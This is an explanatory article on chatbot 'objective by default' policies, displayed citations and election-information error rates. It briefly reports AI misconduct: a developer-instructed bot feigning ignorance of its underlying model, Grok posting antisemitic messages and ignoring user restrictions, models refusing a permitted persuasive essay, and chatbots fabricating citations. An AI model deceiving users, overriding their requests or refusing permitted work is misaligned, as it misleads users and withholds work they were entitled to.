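# Objectivity by default in chatbots, and whether showing sources lets users judge the answers

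## The two promises: an objective answer and sources to judge it by

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users in the United States, and its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Unlike a search engine, which returns a list of pages for the user to read, a chatbot gives one finished answer, usually in a confident tone, and the user has to decide whether to believe it.

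Companies have offered two reassurances about that decision. They say the answer will be objective unless the user asks for something else, and that links to sources will let users check it.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (15 July 2025) states that "ChatGPT should be objective by default", especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete. It describes the goal as helping users "explore multiple perspectives" instead of giving them a single answer. A default applies unless someone instructs otherwise. OpenAI offers settings for giving such instructions, for example about tone, but says these "don't change the facts". The detailed rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Three months later, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gave the company's reason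 for wanting objectivity: people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and "that only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective."

Anthropic has made a similar commitment without relying on the word "objective". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), first published in the New York Times, reports that Anthropic wants people who ask about politics to get "comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses" that leave the conclusion to them. One voter in the article, Mia Taylor of Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude declined to say. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and Claude supplied voter guides, went through the races and advised a vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. This didn't break Anthropic's commitment, since Taylor had asked for help from a declared political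 position, but it shows how easily a user can move Claude away from its default.

OpenAI's claims about displayed sources are on its product and help pages; its July 2025 statement made no promise about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), which announced web search in ChatGPT, put the links under the heading "Go straight to the source" and called them "a way to learn more", a much weaker claim than saying they let users verify an answer. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives firmer advice, telling users to open a cited source "to check that it supports the answer", look at when it was published or updated, and turn to an authoritative source when accuracy matters. It also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

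OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for software developers, states the promise most plainly: "Reliable citations build trust and help readers verify the accuracy of responses." These are separate effects, because readers have to do work to verify an answer but could trust it more just from seeing a link, whether or not the answer deserves it.

OpenAI, then, lets users check its answers but leaves the checking to them. In an early study of ChatGPT search, Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the company promised links to relevant sources but made "no explicit commitment to ensuring the accuracy of those citations". The current help page, which warns about incorrect citations, is consistent with that reading.

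### How an answer and its links come about

These chatbots all run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which. When a chatbot answers from training alone, the model uses those probabilities to write the reply and looks nothing up. It has no information from after the date its training data ends. It writes references the same way, without checking a catalogue, so they can look plausible and still be wrong. McMaster University Library warns that ChatGPT may suggest works by authors who do publish on the subject, but with titles, page numbers and dates that "could be completely fictional". OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* also lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the errors users should expect.

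ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question seems to need current information, or the user can select the search tool. In this step, called retrieval, the system searches the web or another collection and passes text to the model before the model answers. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. In its example, a biotechnology researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, a narrower one such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". If memory is on and a user in San Francisco has mentioned being vegan, ChatGPT may also turn a question about nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones. Two people who type the same words may therefore get answers that draw on different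 pages.

After retrieval, the model writes the answer with the retrieved text in its input, and in many systems it also writes the citations. OpenAI tells developers to decide what the model can cite, present that material clearly and instruct the model how to format its citations. A link in such a system is therefore part of the model's output and can be wrong, like any sentence in the answer.

A citation in ChatGPT is a marker that opens its source when the user selects it; on a desktop computer, pointing at it shows a preview. A "Sources" button opens a list of the cited pages and what OpenAI calls "other relevant links", so the list can include pages that no sentence in the answer cites. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (August 2026) reported that the button had sometimes moved from the foot of the answer into a three-dot menu, so opening the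 list takes another click. OpenAI treats the absence of web sources in an answer as a hint that search may have been off.

### The answer, the source and the fit between them

"Judging an answer by its sources" combines several judgements that can have different results. Suppose a voter asks for the last day to register, and the chatbot gives a date with a link to a county election office. The voter may want to know whether the date is right, whether the county office is a competent and current authority, and whether the linked page gives that date for registration. When a cited page states or implies the claim that carries the link, this is usually called citation support.

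Any of these can fail while the others hold. The county page may support the answer but date from the last election, so the answer is wrong. Or the page may be current, but the chatbot may have mistakenly given its deadline for postal ballots. Or the date may be correct, but the linked page may never mention registration. A voter who checks only that the link leads to a respectable website will miss all these faults.

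Readers also cannot establish citation faithfulness by opening the page. A citation is faithful if the model relied on the page to produce the claim, rather than attaching the link afterwards. A page can support a claim even if the model did not use the page to produce it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The reliability of an answer is how likely it is to be correct and not misleading. Trust is how credible a user says or thinks the answer is. Reliance is acting on the answer or adopting it as one's own. A user can rely on an answer without trusting it, as when someone in a hurry acts on an answer they doubt, or can trust an answer and never use it.

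Voters quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer varied in how much they trusted and relied on chatbots. Robert Siebelink, in Corona, California, showed high trust and high reliance. Faced with 61 candidates for governor, he filled in his ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Chris Johnson, in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate in a primary and was "not sure that everything was correct". Rikki Powers, in Baltimore, opened some of Claude's links to check their accuracy before using its summary to fill in his ballot. He estimated that the whole process took an hour, compared with about 20 hours the last time he voted.

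Whether any of the three relied *well* depends on whether the answers were right, which cannot be determined from the article. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is also a failure. A rise in trust is therefore not enough to count as success. If links make people believe every answer a little more, they will accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, and may be no better at telling them apart. To do what the promise implies, displayed sources must lead people to accept more correct answers or reject more wrong ones, without an equal loss on the other count.

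### How many people, and how many errors

Many people make these decisions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots, and 24% said they use them daily. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. Searching for information was the most common purpose Pew asked about, at 42% of all adults, while 20% had sought medical advice and 13% news. Users also tend to think chatbots make them better informed. Of all adults, 28% said chatbots help how informed they are and 5% said they hurt, and most of the rest don't use chatbots.

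AI-written answers also reach people who never open a chatbot, because Google places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of a results page, and another 10% were unsure. The share who read them falls with age, from 72% of those under 30 to 38% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026).

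*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the survey question. Even the lower figure represents millions of voters. Errors in voting information are also easy to define, because a stated deadline is either right or wrong.

Several groups measured those errors before the midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports the largest of these tests, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The firm put common voter questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions, to seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In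 an October sample, 13.9% of answers on the practicalities of voting were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth.

Other tests found different error rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of answers to generic English prompts as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and ISD judged that 12% of all answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers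 about elections. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its question types. The studies used different questions, chatbots and months, so their figures can't be averaged or read as a trend. The figures on voting practicalities are the most useful here because they concern facts that can be checked against an official page.

A voter who accepted every answer in the October sample would have avoided a factual error about six times in seven, so rejecting them all would have meant losing a great deal of correct information. The voter needs a way to identify the answers that contain errors. Their tone doesn't reveal the errors, but the linked sources could in principle. Innovating for the Public Good counted 1,571,181 citations across 151,872 answers, or about ten per answer.

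### When a displayed source helps

For a link to help someone judge an answer, the system must have chosen a page that is competent and up to date on the point, and the page must support the linked claim. The user must then open the page, compare it with the answer, and correctly decide whether to accept the answer.

A source fully serves its purpose only when all four of these conditions hold, so moderate losses at each step add up. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each condition held four times in five, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold for about 41 answers in 100. A company can use its own engineering to improve the choice of pages and how well they support the answers, but whether users open and judge the pages depends on their time, interest and knowledge.

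A cited page that doesn't support a claim can still be useful to readers who open it, because they can see the mismatch and be wary of the answer. Readers who don't open the link miss that warning and may even be reassured by the citation, so a bad citation does most of its harm to people who don't check it. Links also let outside researchers audit what the systems cite, which is a real benefit but doesn't help a voter who has to fill in a ballot tonight.

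Even if every step in the chain worked, users could not fully check an answer's objectivity by following its links, because balance depends just as much on what the answer omits as on what it includes. An answer about a proposed tax might give four arguments in favour and one against, each with a sound link. A reader who opens all five pages will find every statement supported but will learn little about the arguments the answer left out.

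## What the objective default tells a model to do

Readers can't tell from links what an answer leaves out, so its balance depends on how the developer trained and instructed the model. OpenAI sets out its intentions in the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version puts the rules on objectivity in a chapter called "Seek the truth together" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update in December 2025, mainly about users under 18, and another on August 18, 2026, which clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

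In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec mainly for people, then trains its models toward the behaviour described and tests them against it. The text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models currently do, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can miss cases or teach behaviour nobody intended. The rules are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants, but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT does.

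### The instruction, step by step

The model first has to work out what kind of question it faces. On a factual question, OpenAI wants it to cite evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it can just chat. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. In role-play and creative writing, it should drop the objective point of view.

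If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that slavery is wrong, because OpenAI makes an exception to the objective default for "fundamental human rights violations". The exception doesn't cover euthanasia, so the model should stay neutral on it, although some people on each side of that debate also consider it a matter of fundamental rights. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle may be controversial, since a model that follows it may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

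Where a topic does have several sides, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. OpenAI wants it to divide attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support" rather than equally. The rule doesn't rank these two criteria, which can conflict when a popular view has little evidence behind it.

OpenAI also warns against inventing a dispute. The right answer to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" is yes, and a reply that begins by calling the question complex breaks the rule. The model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't issue blanket condemnations or try to talk the user out of a belief.

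The model should also not volunteer opinions on contested subjects. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts two replies. The model can disclaim any opinion and offer to present different perspectives, or it can call the topic complex, give the case of proponents and critics, and ask for the user's view. If a user insists that it pick a side, the model should point out that its reply doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In OpenAI's example, the model answers such a user with a joke, saying that it is flipping an imaginary coin.

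A separate rule forbids the model to steer users toward any agenda of its own. OpenAI's definition of steering includes manipulation, concealment of relevant facts, selective emphasis, omission of viewpoints and refusal to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI says a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The Spec gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. It rules out both refusing to answer and describing the square as a historic gathering place and a symbol of national pride without mentioning the massacre of 1989.

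Finally, the model shouldn't echo the user. OpenAI calls this sycophancy and says the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion or ask about the reasons for it, but shouldn't change its stance merely to agree. In one example, a user supplies a definition of the Electoral College and remarks that it seems "kind of bad". The approved reply calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one might include. OpenAI rejects both a reply that gushes over the definition and one that vaguely agrees with the complaint.

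### How the wording changed

The heading "Assume an objective point of view" dates from the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published that May. Much of the substance was already in that draft, including neutral language, the best reasoning for each significant perspective, and attention in proportion to each view's support. The draft was blunter about opinions than later versions, stating that the assistant "should not have personal opinions or an agenda to change the user's ..."

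Under a companion rule, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", the assistant was "to inform, not influence". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrated the rule with a conversation about a flat Earth. When the user asks about the Earth's shape, the ideal reply gives the scientific consensus that it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists that it is flat, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the model isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI's example of a non-ideal reply politely refused to endorse the claim and called it a misconception. The company asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it wasn't sure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation, or how anyone should determine what is factual.

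The next major version, released in February 2025, made intellectual freedom an explicit principle. No idea was inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model didn't cause significant harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the approach as avoiding an agenda and "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". The 2024 draft had only listed objectivity among its defaults, while the new version gave each rule a level of authority. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" at user level and "No topic is off limits" one level lower, as a guideline.

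By October 2025, OpenAI had added the sorting of questions by type, the human-rights exception and the warning against false neutrality to the first draft. It had also removed the statement that the assistant shouldn't have opinions from the objectivity rule, although it still treated a disclaimer of opinions as an acceptable reply.

OpenAI also changed its guidance on persuasion. In one example from the October text, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." In the approved reply, the model argues for taxes. In the reply marked as a violation, it says "I'm not here to convince you!", which is close to the reply OpenAI had offered as ideal in the flat-Earth exchange. The cases differ, because the tax sceptic asked for an argument and the flat-Earther hadn't, and even the 2024 draft let users request a one-sided case. Still, OpenAI had stopped presenting reluctance to persuade as a virtue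 in itself.

Some of these revisions, made in September 2025 to several chapters including the one on truth-seeking, drew partly on a public consultation, according to the release notes. For the consultation, OpenAI asked participants to rank four possible replies to a prompt and had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec. It cautioned that the results would depend on which model did the ranking, because the Spec is "inherently underspecified", and gave the rule about presenting views from across the opinion spectrum as an example. If OpenAI's own models can interpret that rule differently, the text alone may not settle for users what a balanced answer looks like.

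### What "default" adds

To decide which instructions can override a default, OpenAI ranks them in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules cannot be overridden, and OpenAI sets the system rules. A developer is a business or programmer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, and their instructions outrank those of the product's users. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one.

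Objectivity is a user-level rule, so both developers and users can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines can also be overridden implicitly, as when a user permits swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that objectivity and truthfulness differ from guidelines because they serve as "anchors for trust and predictability" and shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Complaining about taxes for ten messages isn't a request for a one-sided answer, so the eleventh reply should be as balanced as the first.

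Retrieved web pages normally have no authority. The model can use an opinionated page as information, but it shouldn't follow an instruction on that page to favour one party. The October 2025 revision loosened this slightly by letting models give some tool results implicit authority when that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

A user can override the default with an ordinary request. If a user asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, the model should write it rather than refuse because a cap could harm ecosystems and make people more reliant on cars. It should also write a critique of OpenAI for keeping its advanced models closed. If a user asks it to argue that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply opens with the most important fact against that view, that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions, and then makes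 the one-sided case the user asked for, citing industrialisation.

Developers can change the model's stance. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI broadly allows such customisation, but its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception, and it says it may act against developers who break them.

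"Objective by default" is a fairly strong commitment to people who use ChatGPT directly, but a much weaker one to people who use another company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT, the model must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

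OpenAI's assurance that customisation doesn't change the facts needs a similar qualification. OpenAI gave it in July 2025 when describing settings for tone and style, such as clear explanations for a teacher or empathy for a caregiver. For those settings the assurance agrees with the Spec, since a preference for a warmer tone isn't an instruction to alter the content.

But the Spec lets some instructions override factual accuracy, and "Do not lie" is itself a user-level rule. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred, which is built on GPT-4, to deflect questions about its underlying model. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. In another, a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies them. Nobody is misled in the second case because the user asked for fiction, but the user talking to Fred doesn't know about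 the developer's instruction. OpenAI's 2026 explanation also allows a user to request "a different factual stance", as long as the request is explicit.

Some limits apply regardless of instructions. Root rules include limits on catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, and OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. A developer may therefore build a chatbot that argues for a policy, but not one that manipulates voters on a large scale.

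### A settled fact, a disputed policy and a loaded question

OpenAI's example of a factual question is "Is the Earth flat?" The evidence all points one way, so the model should answer no and shouldn't present a flat Earth as one of two respectable positions. If the user then insists that the Earth is flat, the rule against sycophancy requires the model to keep to its answer. It shouldn't scold the user or keep trying to persuade them unasked, but it should give the evidence if they ask for it. If the user asks it to play a flat-Earther in a comedy sketch, the rule doesn't apply during the sketch.

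Even when nobody disputes the numbers, a model that reports the facts first still has to choose what context to add. In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks for US college-admission test scores by ethnicity and parental education. OpenAI treats a refusal as a violation. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and reports the averages with a citation, including a total of 903 for students whose parents had no high school diploma and 961 for those whose parents had one. It then adds that socioeconomic status and access to good schools, among other factors, influence the differences. This is an interpretation, and a reader could reasonably ask why the model offers that explanation and how much of the gap it accounts for.

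The Spec's example of a disputed policy question is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" One paragraph of the approved answer covers the benefits, including revenue for health care, education and infrastructure, and the argument that an increase is fair because richer people can contribute more. A second covers the drawbacks, which are discouraged investment, slower growth and capital moving to countries with lower taxes. The answer closes by describing the choice as a balance of revenue, economic effects and values, and makes no recommendation.

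The answer gives more than one side, as required, but hardly shows how much weight each deserves. Economists have evidence on how much revenue a particular tax would raise and how many people would move their money, but the answer gives no amounts and cites nothing. Its wording is also slightly uneven, since higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" while the drawbacks "may" or "could" follow. That difference might reflect the evidence, because taxes do raise revenue, or it might be an accident of drafting, and nobody could tell which from the answer alone. A user would have to ask for estimates, and could also ask for an argument for a single side.

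**"Why do politicians keep punishing successful people with higher taxes?"** I invented this example, and the Spec has none quite like it, but its rules cover most of it. The word "punishing" implies that the taxes are a penalty and that politicians intend them as one. The user hasn't explicitly asked for a one-sided answer, so the default still applies. The model should explain why legislators raise taxes on high incomes and why critics see this as a penalty on success, without itself describing the taxes as punishment. It should also check the premise that taxes keep rising, since rates may have fallen in any particular country the user has in mind. The August 2026 update addresses premises of this kind.

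The model could also fail by correcting the user too eagerly. When someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants a plain and friendly yes. It rejects a reply that turns the question into a lesson about the nation's unfinished work for marginalised communities, because that implies there is a correct way to celebrate. By the same reasoning, the model should answer the tax question without lecturing the user about biased language.

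A loaded question can still have a clear answer, and a balanced reply would then be evasive. In one example in the Spec, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word reply. OpenAI approves "Yes" and rejects both "No" and a paragraph about how complex the issue is.

### How Anthropic, Google and xAI put it

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to OpenAI's rule in practice. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence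 is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within limits, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

The two companies differ on whether the model has views to withhold. OpenAI accepts a reply in which the model says it has no opinion on affirmative action, while Anthropic lets Claude acknowledge that it has a view and decline to share it. Anthropic's approach is more candid with users about a possible source of slant, though it doesn't tell them its direction. Anthropic is also stricter about lying. A business may have Claude adopt another name and not reveal the underlying model, but Claude shouldn't actively deny being Claude. Fred's "I'm not sure" would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

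Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app centre on the user's request. If someone asks Gemini for an opinion without giving one of their own, it should respond with a range of views. If someone asks for a particular point of view, it should generally supply it and make clear that the user asked for it. It should also not pass judgement on users' viewpoints. The resulting behaviour is much the same as under OpenAI's default and override, but Google's instructions are much shorter.

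Since May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. The Grok 4 prompt of July 2025 told the model to find sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. It also let Grok ignore a user's restrictions if a subjective political question forced a partisan answer or a certain format. By contrast, OpenAI's model makes a joke of complying when a user demands that it pick a side.

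xAI's rules have also been easy to change. That same month the company deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. A published prompt shows outsiders what the model is told at that moment, which the Model Spec doesn't. It reveals nothing about the training that determines how the model interprets those words.

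### The US federal rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets out the US government's own version of the objective default. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma.

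The first principle overlaps heavily with the Model Spec. The second is harder to apply evenly because the order defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas as ones to avoid. A vendor could read it as a ban on all partisan slant or as a particular warning about progressive slant, and might train a different model depending on which reading it chose.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. The guidance relies mainly on contract terms and disclosure. Agencies must obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and must give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. They don't have to demand the model's internal parameters. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The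 terms apply to new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to existing ones. A vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

These rules cover what agencies buy, so they give no rights to people using ChatGPT or Grok at home. But in one respect they require more openness than OpenAI requires of developers who use its models. The order allows a developer to build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers only if the user prompted them or can readily find out about them. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer can instruct a chatbot to oppose affirmative action and let the user assume that the answer is the model's objective default.

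## What "objective" can mean, and where a default must choose

Two people can agree that a chatbot should be objective and still disagree about a particular answer, because the word has several meanings. OpenAI wrote, in a comment on the objectivity rule in its first Model Spec (May 2024), that it expected this principle to be the most contentious, since people would differ over what is objective.

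### Five senses of the word

Calling something objective is partly praise. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2004) describes the force common to all uses of the word as "I endorse this and you should too". She finds eight senses beyond this endorsement. None reduces to another, and all are matters of degree. With slightly different grouping, five senses matter for a chatbot. Suppose someone asks one whether their country should ban semi-automatic rifles.

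**Accuracy about facts** means getting the death rates, the current law and the research findings right. One sign of accuracy is what Douglas calls convergence, when several methods arrive at the same result. Convergence is weaker evidence when the methods aren't independent, so ten web pages that repeat one press release are hardly better evidence than the press release alone.

**Neutrality between values** means that the answer doesn't rank the liberty of gun owners above the safety of possible victims, or the reverse. Douglas distinguishes it from detachment and value-freedom, which people often confuse with it. Detachment means not letting a wish take the place of evidence, and she thinks every inquiry needs it. Value-freedom means keeping values out of reasoning altogether. She rejects it because someone has to decide which errors would be worse, and hiding that decision only stops others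 from examining it.

**Balance between parties** means treating opposing groups of people equally. An answer might give gun-rights and gun-control groups equal space and still leave out the view of a hunter who would ban handguns but keep rifles, because no large organisation represents that combination of values.

**A fair procedure** gives the same result whoever carries it out, like the marking of a multiple-choice test. It removes personal whim but, as Douglas points out, not values, because people build those into the rules. A rule that gives each side one paragraph would treat a question about rifles the same way as one about the shape of the Earth. The procedure therefore also has to be open to inspection, so that people who disagree with the rules can criticise and change them.

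Objectivity can mean the **absence of a personal standpoint**, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes his three steps towards it. First, we realise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, we realise that the qualities that cause our perceptions also affect other things and can exist when nobody perceives them, so they may not be as they appear. Third, we try to form a conception of their true nature that doesn't depend on any perspective. For example, a room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same.

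The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the chances of science reaching such a view as "fairly slim". The idea suits the rifle question even less, because removing every human perspective would also remove the liberty and safety that people are arguing about, leaving nothing to decide. A chatbot that disclaims any opinion is still far from Nagel's idea. It has only declined to state a view, and its choice of facts may still favor one side.

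### When two senses demand different answers

Suppose a parent asks whether childhood vaccines are safe. An accurate answer is that they are for nearly all children, that serious reactions are rare, and that large studies have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism. An answer balanced between the two sides would give health agencies and vaccine sceptics similar space, and the parent could easily conclude that the evidence is divided. A short answer can't do both, and OpenAI's default is to emphasise the best-supported position on factual questions, which favours accuracy here.

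The default is less clear when a user asks for an argument. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports that five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers concluded that the models had followed the Spec on factual accuracy but broken its rules on presenting any point of an opinion spectrum and on leaving no topic off limits. They compared the request with an example in the Spec in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The two requests aren't closely comparable, because the essay would have to defend a false thesis, whereas a tobacco company's plan can be true throughout.

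Zhang and colleagues also argue that vaccines have moved from scientific consensus towards political dispute, which raises the question of whose account of the facts a model should follow. The political dispute doesn't change the medical evidence. If a model treated every politicised fact as an open question, any group could get a fact presented as unsettled by campaigning against it.

Even accuracy can be interpreted in more than one way. In another of the study's cases, a parent wants a homeschool science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The model supplies a detailed outline without the two topics. Zhang and colleagues had other models judge whether answers complied with the Spec. OpenAI's o3 passed this one because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for deliberately leaving out two well-established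 theories. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, so capable models can reach opposite verdicts under the same rules. The researchers wrote their prompts to force conflicts between principles, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary questions cause such disagreement.

The rifle question is easier in one respect, because a model can separate much of the evidence from the values. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) proposes that models do this and give conditional advice, such as "if X is what you value then do Y". The model could estimate how many deaths a ban would prevent, give the uncertainty, and explain what follows for someone who prioritises safety and for someone who prioritises self-defence.

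Description and evaluation can never be fully separated, because some words do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dangerous technology". "Assault weapon" is similar, since gun-control groups use it as a plain description while many gun owners hear an accusation in it.

### How much room each view gets

A model that presents several views has to decide how much space to give each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of defensible views, however many people hold each one. Distributional pluralism means matching how common the views are in some group of people, which the paper writes as

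$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g).$$

Here the probability that the model *M* gives answer *y* to question *x* should be close to the frequency of that answer among the humans *H* in the reference group *g*. The choice of *g* matters a lot. Suppose 2% of immunologists and 20% of all adults doubt a vaccine's safety. The model should then express doubt about ten times as often when *g* is all adults as when it is immunologists.

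False balance means presenting a poorly supported view as the equal of a well-supported one. The best-known evidence of it comes from a study of climate reporting, *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, which analysed articles from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation as causes of global warming, although climate scientists had by then largely agreed that humans contributed. Taking a position between the two views is no safer, because a position gains no evidence merely from being in the middle, as the sociologist Max Weber argued a century ago (according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

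Under Wikipedia's rule against false balance, called due weight, editors should cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. Prominence among the public or editors doesn't count. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't treat a flat Earth as a possibility, though a separate article can describe flat-Earth belief at length.

Due weight works well for questions about vaccines but less well for questions about rifles. Reliable sources can show what researchers have found about gun deaths, but a count of publications can't show how much liberty is worth. It mostly measures what academics and journalists choose to write about. The rule also shifts part of the argument to which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about this on public discussion pages, and anyone can read an article's edit history. ChatGPT users have no comparable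 record of why an answer gave one view more space than another.

OpenAI's rule resembles due weight. The first draft tied the attention a view gets to "the level of support for each view", and Mowshowitz suspected that this let popular opinion decide both attention and truth. That reading is harsh, since the same passage mentions reliable sources, but "support" can mean either evidence or popularity, and OpenAI's later wording includes both.

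### The same dispute in journalism

Journalists were arguing about what "objective" means long before chatbots existed. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, borrowed Nagel's phrase in *The View from Nowhere* (2010) to criticise a habit of American political reporting. He argued that reporters place themselves between two camps, show no view of their own, and ask the audience to trust them because of it. In his view, this hides their standpoint and excuses them from finding out which camp is right. He prefers reporters to disclose their standpoint and show their evidence. He does not object to objectivity if it means grounding claims in verifiable facts.

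Martin Baron, a former executive editor of the Washington Post, defended objectivity in *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* (2023). For him it means that reporters start with an open mind, investigate thoroughly, and then say plainly what they have found. He denied that it means neutrality or giving both sides equal time. Bill Keller, who had edited the New York Times, also defended objectivity in a 2013 exchange with the journalist Glenn Greenwald, arguing that reporters who have publicly declared their politics will be tempted to defend them and to play down facts that don't fit.

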